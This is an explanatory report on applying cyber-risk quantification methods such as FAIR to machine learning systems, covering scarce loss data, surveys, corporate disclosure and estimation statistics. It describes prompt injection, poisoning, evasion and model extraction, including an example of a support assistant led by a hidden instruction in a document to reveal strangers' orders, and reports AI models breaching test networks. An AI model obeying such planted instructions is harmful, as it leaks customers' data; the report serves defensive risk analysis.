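# Why cyber-security risk management is hard to apply to machine learning systems

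## What does cyber-risk management need to know, and how well does it work for ordinary software?

Cyber-security risk management means deciding which threats to an organisation's computer systems deserve attention, how much to spend against them, and what to do about the danger that remains. It developed around ordinary software such as databases, web servers and email. Many organisations that practise it now also run machine learning (ML) systems. These include software that learns its behaviour from data, as well as the data, code, tools and services around the learned model. Attackers can target these systems too, and managers would like to handle such attacks with the methods they already have. How well those methods work depends on the quality of a few estimates.

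### The risk cycle

Cyber-risk management is a cycle. An organisation first identifies which of its assets are worth attacking, who might attack them and how. It then estimates how often an attack would succeed and how much harm it would do, decides how to treat the risk, and monitors the result, because estimates become outdated as systems, staff and attackers change.

An organisation can treat a risk in four ways. It can reduce the risk with a control, a technical or organisational safeguard that makes losses rarer or smaller. It can avoid the risk by giving up the activity, for instance by no longer storing card numbers. It can transfer part of the cost to someone else through insurance or a contract. Or it can accept the risk and pay for any losses itself. Most firms buy controls until further ones look too expensive, insure some of the residual risk (the risk left once the controls are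 in place) and accept the rest.

The *Compendium of Risk Management Frameworks with Potential Interoperability* (2022), from ENISA, the European Union's cyber-security agency, lists more than twenty frameworks for organising this work. Many security frameworks require a risk assessment but don't explain how to do one. The *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, from the Open Group, an industry consortium that writes technical standards, aims to fill that gap by expressing risk as an amount of money.

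### Frequency, magnitude and the FAIR method

Two quantities do most of the work. Loss event frequency is the expected number of loss-causing events in a year. Loss magnitude is the cost of one such event. Together they give the annual loss expectancy:

annual loss expectancy = loss event frequency × average loss magnitude

Suppose a firm keeps its customer records in a database and expects a breach once in five years, or 0.2 times a year, at an average cost of $500,000. Its annual loss expectancy is 0.2 × $500,000 = $100,000. A vendor offers a control for $30,000 a year that would halve the frequency of breaches. Expected losses would fall to 0.1 × $500,000 = $50,000 a year, a saving of $50,000. After paying for the control, the firm would be $20,000 a year better off.

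The calculation is simple, but its result depends heavily on the estimates. If the true frequency without the control is only 0.1, the control saves $25,000 a year, $5,000 less than it costs. If the frequency estimate is right but the control prevents a fifth of breaches instead of half, it saves $20,000 a year and still costs $30,000. At the estimated frequency, the control has to prevent at least 30% of breaches to pay for itself, so the firm needs to know how effective it is.

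A common way to build up the two quantities is FAIR, short for Factor Analysis of Information Risk. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss" and splits each half into factors that an analyst may find easier to estimate. In terms of averages, the arithmetic is:

loss event frequency = contact frequency × probability of action × susceptibility

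average loss magnitude = primary loss + (chance of secondary loss × size of secondary loss)

Contact frequency is how often an attacker is in a position to act against the asset. Probability of action is the chance that an attacker in that position goes ahead, which for a rational attacker depends on the gain, effort and danger they perceive. Multiplying the two gives the number of attempts a year. Susceptibility is the chance that an attempt ends in a loss. If the firm faced forty serious attempts a year and one in two hundred succeeded, the result would be its 0.2 losses a year.

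Susceptibility in turn depends on whether the attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defences, and FAIR places both on a percentile scale of the whole attacker population. A control rated 70% to 90% should stop every attacker below the 70th percentile and none above the 90th. The FAIR Institute calls these measurements abstract, and nobody can take them directly from a log.

On the cost side, primary loss follows directly from the event. Secondary loss comes from the reactions of customers, regulators, investors and other outsiders, and may not occur. The firm's $500,000 might consist of $200,000 in direct costs plus a 60% chance of a further $500,000. FAIR sorts losses into six forms: lost productivity, response costs, replacement costs, fines and judgments, reputation damage and lost competitive advantage.

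Managers want to know how much losses vary from year to year, which an average doesn't show. If breaches arrive independently at an average rate of 0.2 a year, about 82% of years have none, 16% have one and just under 2% have more. The $100,000 is an average over many years without a breach and a few expensive ones. Analysts therefore enter ranges instead of single figures and run simulations. The Open Group asks for a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value, with the range wide enough to contain the true value nine times in ten. It trains estimators by asking them to choose between two ways to win $1,000. They can bet that the true value falls inside their range, or spin a wheel that pays out 90% of the time. Anyone who prefers the wheel has made the range too narrow.

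In the simulation, known as the Monte Carlo method, a computer randomly draws a number of breaches for one imaginary year, draws a cost for each and adds up the costs, then repeats this thousands of times. Sorting the imaginary years by cost gives a loss exceedance curve, which shows the probability that a year's losses will exceed any given sum. Suppose the firm's breach costs follow a log-normal distribution, in which most losses are modest and a few are very large, with a median of $200,000 and the same average of $500,000. Then one breach in twenty costs more than about $1.9 million, and the firm has roughly a 1% chance of losing that much in any given year. A board might accept an average annual loss of $100,000 and still want insurance against a loss of $1.9 million.

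The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) divides controls into loss prevention controls, which lower the frequency of losses, and loss mitigation controls, which lower their magnitude. The original FAIR model does not describe how controls affect its risk factors, as the FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Framework for Effective Cyber Risk Management* (2025) acknowledges, so analysts had to estimate the effect. A later extension addresses this gap. The 2025 document also notes that analysts have traditionally relied on expert estimates for their inputs. FAIR can organise what a firm knows from any source of data, but it does not provide that knowledge.

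### The same firm with a support assistant

Suppose the firm now adds a support assistant, a chat program that runs on another company's language model. That company is the provider, and the firm, which puts the model to use, is the deployer. The assistant can read the customer records to answer questions about orders. This gives an attacker a second way to reach the records, and the firm needs the same kinds of input for this route as for the first.

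| Input | Breach of the database | Attack through the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | How many attempts a year, and what share succeed? | How often will somebody try to make the assistant give up records, and how often will it comply? |
| Cost | What do investigation, notification, fines and lost customers come to? | What do the same items come to, given how many records the assistant can reach before anyone notices? |
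| Who pays | How much falls on the firm and how much on its insurer? | How much falls on the firm, the provider, either one's insurer, or the customers? |
| Effect of controls | What share of breaches does a second login factor prevent? | What share of attacks does a filter, or narrower access to records, prevent? |

An analysis under the Open Group's standard begins by naming a primary stakeholder, the party that owns or answers for the asset and bears the loss. For the database, that is plainly the firm. For the assistant, the primary stakeholder is less clear, because the records belong to one company and the model to another.

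The attacks also differ. Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. For example, a fraudster might adjust a transaction until a fraud detector accepts it. Poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from or retrieves, so that the model later misbehaves. Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a language model reads, so that it follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Prompt injection is the obvious worry for the firm's assistant, because a customer's message or an attached document could contain an instruction to look up somebody else's order.

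These differ from attacks made with AI, though the two are easily confused. A criminal who clones a manager's voice to get a payment approved is using a model as a tool, and the victim may not own a model at all. Ordinary model errors are different again. If the assistant invents a refund policy, the firm may lose money even though nobody attacked it. The Open Group's standard likewise separates malicious events from errors, failures and acts of nature. Under the standard, analysts should also split a scenario in two when the attackers, their routes or their frequencies differ significantly. These distinctions matter in practice because a count of voice-cloning frauds doesn't show how often prompt injection succeeds, and a filter that catches hidden instructions will not stop the assistant from making up a policy.

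### Cyber losses and the missing data

None of these inputs is easy to obtain, even for ordinary software. In the best-known survey of the empirical research, Woods and Böhme (2021) found that neither typical nor extreme cyber losses were exceptional. They also found that researchers disagreed about whether data breaches were becoming more frequent, and that the stock-market losses of companies hit by cyber incidents were shrinking over time.

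The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry research body, puts the median annual loss from a breach at nearly $3 million, up from $190,000 fifteen years earlier, and the average among the costliest tenth of events above $28 million. Cyentia's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* had put the typical loss at about $200,000, based on ten years of publicly discoverable incidents. Some of the rise could come from a change in which breaches become known, but a firm still using Cyentia's figure may be underestimating its loss magnitude by a factor of more than ten.

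The data behind such figures are scarce. He, Jin and Li (2024), in *Modeling and management of cyber risk*, attribute the shortage to organisations' reluctance to reveal details of their incidents. Most of the open databases they list do not record financial losses. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counts compromised records, and the US National Vulnerability Database lists software flaws. Dollar figures are held in a subscription database of publicly reported losses and in private collections of insurance claims. Breach notification laws in the European Union, Australia and every US state have helped, but a breach notice need not include what the breach cost.

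Because there are so few sources, estimates often rely on the same ones. Cyentia drew its loss figures from Advisen, one of the private collections. The UK government's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* used a later Cyentia study as one of its main sources. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), which proposes a method for simulating losses from software flaws, also refers to Cyentia for its cost parameters. Agreement among these estimates is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones would be.

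Asking firms directly does not solve the problem. *More Security, less Harm?* (von Skarczinski, Dreissigacker and Teuteberg, 2022) drew on interviews with a representative sample of 5,000 German firms. Of these, 2,004 described their most severe incident of the previous twelve months, 996 gave their own estimate of its cost, and 493 gave answers complete enough for the main analysis. The cost estimates left out damage to reputation.

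Experts also disagree about the shape of the loss distribution. Cyentia found that a log-normal curve fitted its data well. Von Skarczinski and Teuteberg, using data from 5,000 German organisations, got a better fit from a modified extreme-value distribution, a type of curve that statisticians use for rare large events. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* recommends the log-normal but warns that it understates the extreme tail. The choice of curve hardly matters to a firm deciding on a $30,000 control, but it matters a good deal to an insurer holding thousands of policies, especially because cyber losses can be correlated, meaning that a shared cause hits many firms together. One estimate, cited by He and colleagues, is that a cyber event at any of the five most active US banks would spill over to other banks and impair, on average, 38% of bank assets.

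Classifying cyber incidents more finely has helped little. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why cyber risk classifications may be mispricing insurance cover* describes research in which only one classification scheme gave meaningful results on all four statistical tests, and its advantage was modest.

### Do controls work?

Woods and Böhme warned that attention to harms alone "breeds fatalism" and offered a causal model instead. As von Skarczinski and colleagues explain it, the model relates harm to threat, security and exposure. Threat is the only condition that harm requires. Security weakens the link between threat and harm, while exposure strengthens it, since a firm with more ways in and more to take will suffer more from the same attackers. Researchers can't observe these factors directly, so they infer them from indicators, such as how fast a firm applies software updates or how many network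 ports it leaves open.

Statistics that leave out threat and exposure can make a useful security control look harmful. Suppose 100 firms attract attackers and 100 do not, and a control halves the chance of a breach, from 60% to 30% for the attractive targets and from 10% to 5% for the others. Ninety of the attractive targets buy it, and ten of the others do. We would expect 27 or 28 breaches among the 100 firms with the control and 15 among the 100 without it. A simple comparison would suggest that the control increases breaches, even though it halved the risk for every firm that bought it. Woods and Böhme showed that relationships of this kind produce spurious findings in which firms that spend more on security, or apply more updates, suffer more compromises.

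Timing causes a similar problem, because firms often buy protection after a breach. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues faced both problems when they analysed an official survey of Israeli businesses. In the raw data, firms with more precautions reported more incidents. To get round this, they needed something unconnected with recent attacks that led some firms to take more precautions. They used guidance that Israel's National Cyber Directorate had issued in June 2017, and compared firms that had fully implemented it with firms that knew of it but had not. They also allowed for size, industry and other features that attract attackers.

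The sign then reversed. For the riskiest firms, adopting all six basic measures, such as two-factor login and prompt updates, cut the probability of an incident over twelve months from 80% to 42%. This is about the best evidence there is that ordinary security works, but the method assumes that the guidance affected incidents only through the precautions in the questionnaire. A firm diligent enough to work through 140 pages of instructions may be careful in other ways too. Incidents also included unsuccessful attempts that the security team had to handle. Only about a tenth of the firms with incidents reported any harm, too few to estimate the effect on costs.

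The same pattern appears across the financial sector. *The drivers of cyber risk* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) found that financial firms face more attacks than firms in other industries but lose less on average, and attributed this to the sector's heavier spending on security.

It is harder to establish which controls are effective. Woods and Böhme could not determine this from the academic studies then available. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviewed 18 studies, eleven of them from industry, and found that reducing the attack surface (the parts of a system that an outsider can reach) was the most effective step, followed by applying updates quickly. In a study by the insurance broker Marsh, firms that did not harden their systems were 5.58 times as likely to make an insurance claim as firms that did.

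Multi-factor authentication, which adds a second login step, gave the oddest result. A Microsoft study of individual accounts found that it cut the risk of compromise by 99%, but in Marsh's study of whole organisations it ranked last of eleven controls, with a ratio of 1.44. If the firm's $30,000 control were multi-factor authentication, and every breach began with a stolen login, the Microsoft figure would imply savings of $99,000 a year. A ratio of 1.44 means about 31% fewer claims, which would save about $31,000, barely more than the control's price. The review suggests that uneven rollout within companies may weaken the effect, or that Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers. It concludes more generally that how a firm runs a control matters more than whether it has one.

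Few of the 18 studies could separate cause from correlation, none was a randomised trial, and some vendors were measuring their own products. The review also casts doubt on tests done only on paper. In one exercise, researchers drew 200 known software flaws at random and checked them against four imaginary companies. A British set of basic controls at least partly dealt with 98.5% of the flaws that applied. But attackers choose which flaws to use, and they only ever use about 5% of known flaws, so a list of weaknesses does not give a loss event frequency.

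Much of what people say about the difficulty of AI risk was already true of databases and email. Firms keep quiet about their losses, the worst losses are hard to model, one failure can hurt many companies, attackers change their methods, and nobody can put a reliable percentage on how well most controls work. Ordinary IT at least has some loss history (records of past events and their costs), brokers who pool claims, public catalogues of flaws, and vendors who issue patches. Showing that ML systems are harder takes separate evidence that attacks on models lack these supports, that dependence on a few providers makes losses more likely to occur together, that the division of liability and responsibility between provider and deployer is less settled, or that the effectiveness of controls for models has been measured even less.

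Machine learning systems may be harder to assess because of how developers make them. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the uncertainty about advanced AI to two causes. One is the familiar problem of missing historical data. The other is that no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic exists, because developers fit the model to data instead of designing it part by part. An engineer can usually find the faulty setting behind a database leak, but there may be no equivalent setting to find when the support assistant reveals a stranger's order history.

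## Why is there so little loss history for attacks on ML systems?

A firm estimating how often its customer database will be breached can start from other companies' breaches. For its AI support assistant, it would want similar records showing how many companies ran such an assistant, for how long, how many of them lost data to an attacker and how much each loss cost. No public database comes close to providing this. Thousands of published reports describe AI causing harm, but most involve no attack on a model, and very few come from the organisation that ran the system.

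### What the databases hold

Counting attacks requires a definition. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI security incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm. Its list of harms covers injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of legal rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment, but does not expressly mention what a firm spends investigating a leak. The paper also distinguishes incidents from vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that attackers exploit, because one vulnerability can lead to many incidents or none.

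Their updated paper compares nine collections as they stood in July 2026. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) compiled one of the smallest in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, combining earlier reports with incidents they gathered themselves.

| Collection | Run by | Entries | Subject | Where entries come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Government body | Over 16,600 | All kinds of AI harm, including attacks on AI | Press, research papers |
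| Huntr | Industry | Over 2,300 | Software security | Registered users |
| AI Risk Database | Industry | Over 2,000 | AI security only | Registered users |
| AVID | Non-profit | Over 1,500 | All kinds | Press, research papers |
| AI Incident Database | Non-profit | Over 1,500 | All kinds | Press, research papers |
| Deepfake DB | Academics | 200 | Attacks made with AI | Press |
| LVE | Academics | 136 | All kinds | Press, research papers, registered users |
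| Grosse and colleagues | Academics | 32 | Ethics, security and AI security | Anonymous reports |
| MITRE case studies | Government | 31 | All kinds | Press, research papers |

The collections contain more than 24,000 entries in total, but this is a poor count of harmful incidents. The collections overlap, and more than two-thirds of the entries come from the OECD's monitor, which groups news reports automatically or by topic and includes hazards that harmed nobody.

 

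In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked each of the monitor's reports to see whether harm had occurred and whether AI had contributed to it. After merging duplicates, they were left with 6,129 incidents from the monitor.

Six of the nine collections draw on the press. Journalists cover events that are visible and easy to explain, such as a fake video of a politician, and are less likely to hear that a fraud detector has been letting through doctored transactions. Registered users can submit reports to Huntr, the AI Risk Database and LVE, but these collections hold reproducible failures, so they are closer to lists of flaws than records of losses. As with ordinary software, such lists do not show how often attackers exploit the flaws.

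That leaves the 32 incidents from Grosse and colleagues as the only collection in the table based on anonymous reports, and some of the 32 came from earlier publications. Bieringer's group does not count first-hand entries, but first-hand accounts of real attacks probably make up a tiny share of the 24,000. Among the 32 incidents, published accounts left out so much about the company and its application that nobody could properly study the attackers' motives. Many of the incidents stemmed from a failure to follow ordinary good practice in security and privacy, which suggests that some attackers reached the model through weaknesses that any security team would recognise.

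Larger counts exist, but they mostly cover things other than attacks on ML systems. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a US research organisation, examined 713 public incidents involving generative AI and 249 lawsuits for *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, September 2026). Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that misinformation and deepfakes account for 599 of the incidents (84%), and that 150 of the lawsuits (60%) concern intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. Any attacks on models are among the remaining 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits, which also include model errors, privacy violations and other failures.

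The deployer in our example would learn even less from these figures, because they include few companies that merely use AI, as Sellers (2026) points out in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*. The number of lawsuits is also uncertain. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found more than 700 generative AI lawsuits in the United States between 2020 and 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Patent and copyright claims together made up about 23% of them. Two careful counts of lawsuits differ almost threefold even though court records are public, and attacks on models leave no such public record.

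### Why surveys disagree

Surveying companies directly should avoid relying on press reports, but the results vary widely. HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI, surveyed 150 security and data science leaders for its *AI Threat Landscape Report 2024*, and 77% said they had identified a breach of their AI in the past year. In a 2025 survey of 302 cyber-security leaders by the advisory firm Gartner, 32% reported an attack on an AI application through its prompt in the previous twelve months, and 29% reported an attack on the infrastructure of their generative AI applications.

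The figure was much lower in an earlier academic survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), which found that 24 of 139 practitioners (17.3%) had ever encountered a "circumvention" of their AI systems.

The gap is too large to be due to chance. With random samples, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way for HiddenLayer's 77% and about five for Gartner's 32%. But the samples were very different. Grosse's group recruited through personal contacts and online communities of ML practitioners, and fewer than a quarter of the participants were ML engineers. About 40% worked at organisations that were still starting to develop models or getting them into production, so outsiders had little to attack. HiddenLayer and Gartner surveyed people in charge of security, who are more likely to hear about attacks.

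Definitions matter at least as much, because "breach" could mean anything from a stolen model to a leaked password on a server that happens to run one. In Gartner's survey, 62% of respondents reported a deepfake attack, about twice the share that reported an attack through a prompt. The 62% could appear in a headline about "AI attacks", but it counts attacks in which criminals use models as tools, not attacks on ML systems.

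The practitioner survey shows how much a loose definition can inflate a result. Grosse and colleagues asked the 24 people to describe what had happened, and nine gave no usable detail. Six described data breaches, and four described ordinary security problems, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Only five, or 3.6% of the whole sample, described an attack on machine learning. Three of these were evasion and two were poisoning. Two of the evasion cases involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. In one poisoning case, staff at a partner firm who feared that automation would replace them stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

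Reading the answers therefore reduced the share from 17.3% to 3.6%. Nobody knows whether HiddenLayer's figure would fall as much if its answers were read the same way, and the company has little commercial reason to find out because it sells protection for models. Even a perfectly worded survey of this kind would not give a loss event frequency, because it counts a firm attacked once the same as a firm attacked every week, and an attempt the same as a loss. The 2022 question also covered no fixed period.

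### Few attacks, or few that anyone notices

The simplest explanation for the thin record is that attackers rarely attack models. One participant in the 2022 survey said that traditional attacks also work on AI systems and still seemed the most common. Among participants who dismissed poisoning as irrelevant to them, the most common reason, given by 14, was that outsiders had no access to the training data. Eight doubted that anyone would want to try. About half of the sample thought an attack in the following year was unlikely or very unlikely.

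These answers were reasonable for the systems of the time and may well have been right. They don't apply well to the support assistant, because anyone with a customer account can send it text and the records it can look up are worth stealing. A low rate of attacks on closed, internal models in 2022 is weak evidence of how often assistants that read messages from strangers will be attacked.

Attacks may also go unnoticed. A stolen database often turns up for sale, and ransomware victims receive a ransom demand. But when an evasion attack succeeds, the log shows that the model accepted a transaction, which is routine. Model extraction consists of queries, which the model is meant to answer. If an assistant reveals a stranger's order, the transcript contains the evidence, but somebody has to read it and work out whether an attacker's instruction or a mistake caused the leak.

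Participants in the survey had trouble with this distinction. Six of those who considered evasion relevant attributed it to something other than security, and one suggested overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely. Another participant described something "kind of like a poisoning attack", in which a very common family of malicious software had skewed the training data and made a new model worse than its predecessor, but the cause was a badly configured filter. People can mistake errors for attacks as well as attacks for errors, so better detection would remove some incidents from the record and add others. Only 29% of the participants claimed any knowledge of attacks on machine learning, so they probably mistook attacks for errors more often than errors for attacks.

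Attacks on ML systems may have little loss history because they are rare or because they go unnoticed. If they are rare, a firm is right to spend little on preventing them. If they are common but unnoticed, the firm should spend more, because they are already causing it harm, perhaps in the form of fraud losses or customer complaints.

### Incidents that companies do not report

Even when a company knows about an attack, it may not disclose it. Allmendinger and colleagues provide the best measurement of how often companies disclose AI incidents in general. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies registered with the SEC must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can face legal liability for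 misleading statements.

Two language models sorted incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk, and on a sample of 100 incidents the main model agreed closely with a human coder. For the 1,901 incidents where a company had filed reports both before and after the event, the researchers checked whether the reports mentioned the matching type of risk. The company mentioned it neither before nor after in half of the cases (950), both times in 845, and only afterwards in 99.

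Companies can mention a risk without reporting that it has led to an incident. Nearly half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). Meta's annual report of January 2026, for instance, listed prompt injection against AI agents as something that might happen. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, Meta had added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already occurred.

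The true share is probably even lower than 1.7%, because the study left out incidents that companies managed to keep quiet. Every incident it counted was already public, usually because a journalist had written about it.

The figures need care when applied to attacks, because the study covers all kinds of AI harm and its category of system failures combines attacks with errors and unreliable performance. Companies did better than average on security vulnerabilities, which belong to a group of risk types for which they had failed to mention between 30% and 42% of incidents. The unmentioned share of all incidents also fell, from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Firms that only deployed somebody else's system had mentioned the risk beforehand in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for firms that built one.

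Five large companies account for 76% of the matched incidents, and a single incident may be too small to interest investors in a company the size of Alphabet. The study does not cover private companies, so it includes no filings from OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Some laws now require serious incidents to be reported to authorities, but those reports need not be made public.

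### Costs under other headings

A firm can notice, report and pay for an attack on an ML system without the incident adding anything to the loss history of ML systems. Suppose an attacker uses a firm's AI support assistant to extract 10,000 customer records. The firm pays for lawyers, notification letters and a regulator's fine, and claims on its cyber policy. The insurer correctly records a data breach, but unless someone also records that the attacker got in through the assistant, the loss is counted with ordinary breaches.

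*AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) describes a November 2026 report in which the insurer Allianz Commercial says that AI losses are frequently underreported and hard to quantify or attribute, and that most insurers are not yet set up to track them. Many of the losses end up as claims under cyber, product liability or directors' and officers' liability policies (the last of these covers claims against a company's managers). Employees also use public AI tools without approval, so a firm may not know that a model contributed to a loss.

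*Allianz* (2026), the company's announcement on LiveNews.co.nz, reports that AI rose from tenth to second place in Allianz's 2026 ranking of business risks, yet claims data would not put it among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. Mislabelled claims could explain part of the gap, though an insurer has an interest in that explanation. Executives may also be worrying about losses that have not happened yet. Allianz's own examples of large claims are accidents involving allegedly defective AI safety systems in vehicles, and shareholder suits over misleading statements about AI. Neither involves an attack on a model, so even if every such claim were labelled correctly, the firm would still have no cost for its scenario.

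The research on disclosure doesn't supply the missing loss data. Allmendinger and colleagues could see what companies wrote but not what incidents cost, so they could not tell whether an undisclosed incident had cost little or had been expensive but hidden.

### How little a few incidents can tell

Suppose the firm finds a good record anyway, from companies that have run similar assistants for a combined 100 system-years (one system-year is one system in use for one year), and none has suffered a loss. Entering a frequency of zero would be a mistake.

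If losses arrive independently at a constant rate of *r* per system-year, the chance of seeing none in 100 system-years is e^(−100*r*), which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.03. So 100 system-years without a loss is compatible, at the 95% level, with a rate of up to about 3% a year. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing three by the number of system-years.

Now suppose the record contains two losses. The obvious estimate is 2% a year, but the 95% range runs from about 0.2% to 7%. If the true rate is at the bottom of that range, the chance of seeing two or more losses is only 2.5%, and if it is at the top, the chance of seeing two or fewer is also 2.5%. The table shows what this range means for a firm that expects each loss to cost $500,000, and how much data it would take to narrow the range.

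| Losses recorded | System-years | Best estimate | 95% range or upper limit | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | None from the count alone | Up to 3.0% | Up to $15,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 2% | 0.24% to 7.2% | $1,200 to $36,000 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 2% | 1.2% to 3.1% | $6,100 to $15,400 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 2% | 1.6% to 2.4% | $8,100 to $12,200 |

With two losses on record, a filter that costs $8,000 a year and halves the frequency of losses could save the firm anywhere from about $600 to $18,000 a year, so the firm cannot tell from the data whether to buy it. With 100 losses on record, the range would narrow to between about $4,100 and $6,100, and the firm could confidently reject the filter. But recording 100 losses would take 5,000 system-years of comparable experience, and the firm would need still more data if the $500,000 cost per loss were also uncertain.

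Missing reports widen the range further. If companies notice and report only one loss in five, having no reported losses over 100 system-years is compatible with a true rate of 15%. The firm doesn't know what share of losses is reported, so it cannot simply correct for the missing ones. The calculation also treats the systems as independent, which is doubtful when many of them run on the same model.

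### When the past stops predicting

The arithmetic also assumes a constant rate. Suppose a company runs 25 assistants for four years while the annual frequency of losses doubles each year, from 0.5% to 1%, 2% and 4%. It should expect just under two losses over the 100 system-years, and would sensibly estimate a rate of about 2%. In the fifth year the true rate is 8%, which is above the top of the range in the table. When the rate is rising, adding older data makes the estimate look more precise but moves it further from the current rate.

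Attack capability rose faster than that in 2026, at least in tests. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI then spent five months on a much harder network called Zero Energy, which had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

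Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." A forecaster who had only GPT-5.6 Sol's record would have seen a failure in every run.

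The security company Irregular found a large but less complete advance in a second set of tests, which compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top tier.

These models attacked ordinary networks and software, so the results don't measure how often prompt injection or evasion succeeds. The results are still relevant to ML systems because a model's weights, training data and access credentials sit on ordinary networks, and an intruder who reaches them can copy the model or poison its data. The conditions also favoured the attacker, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra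 access at the start. Defenders can use the same models to find their own weak points before attackers do.

In FAIR's terms, cheaper attacks raise the probability of action. Susceptibility may rise too, since an unchanged control that stopped 80% of attackers last year may stop fewer this year. Businesses are already reporting more cyber incidents as AI speeds up attacks, according to Marsh data in Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Those are attacks made with AI, so their growth can't simply be applied to attacks on models.

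The target changes as well as the attacker. A provider can change the model behind the support assistant without telling the firm, and the new version may resist an attack that worked on the old one or be vulnerable to one that didn't. A database administrator usually knows when the software has changed and can decide which past incidents still apply. The firm running the assistant may have a year of records with no incidents and not know that they cover a model the provider has since replaced.

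## Can incident reporting supply the missing data?

Breach notification laws gave researchers some of their data on stolen databases, and reporting rules for AI might do the same for attacks on models. Regulators, standards bodies and researchers have begun to set up reporting schemes. To help a firm estimate its losses, the reports would have to include what each incident cost, and somebody would also have to count the systems that had no incidents.

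### The list of ordinary software flaws

Since 1999, security teams have shared a public list of known flaws called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) explains that a vendor reserves a number on the list once it has accepted a report or confirmed a flaw, and publishes the entry later. Before then, the vendor can prepare a fix. Once the entry is public, an administrator can check whether a server runs an affected version and install the patch.

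This works for some parts of an ML system. One entry from 2023 concerns TensorFlow, a software library for building models, and its developers could correct the code as they would in any other software. But suppose a customer discovers that a sentence in an attached document makes our firm's support assistant reveal other people's orders. The provider has no faulty line of code to correct. The "version" could mean the provider's model, the firm's written instructions to it or the records it searches. The same document may work on only three attempts in ten, because chat models usually pick their words partly at random. And if the provider trains the model to resist that sentence, a reworded one may still succeed.

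Because of such differences, the position paper *Mind the Gap* by Bieringer and colleagues argues that existing reporting methods will fail for AI security. Nearly every model has the same general weaknesses, so another list of them would teach defenders little. They need to know which weaknesses attackers exploit, and in what kinds of system. Attacks on models can also succeed one query at a time, which makes them hard to count. If somebody sends the assistant 500 messages and obtains eleven strangers' orders, the firm could report one incident or eleven, and its loss event frequency would depend on which it chose.

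In *Securing AI*, researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describe patches for ML flaws as often partial and expensive, and expect users to take on more of the work of protection. They also found that attacks on ML were brittle and had done less damage in the real world than in laboratories. That finding predates companies connecting chat assistants to customer records, so it deserves less weight now.

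One can reasonably argue that models should not be treated as special. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes the view that a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it passes through a database query or a language model. The paper's study of 264 AI vendors suggests that many think roughly this way. Ninety-six (36%) had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their rules. Those 48 were most open to reports of AI flaws when the result looked like an ordinary security failure.

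| Type of flaw | Times vendors accept it | Times vendors exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented answers) | 1 | 6 |

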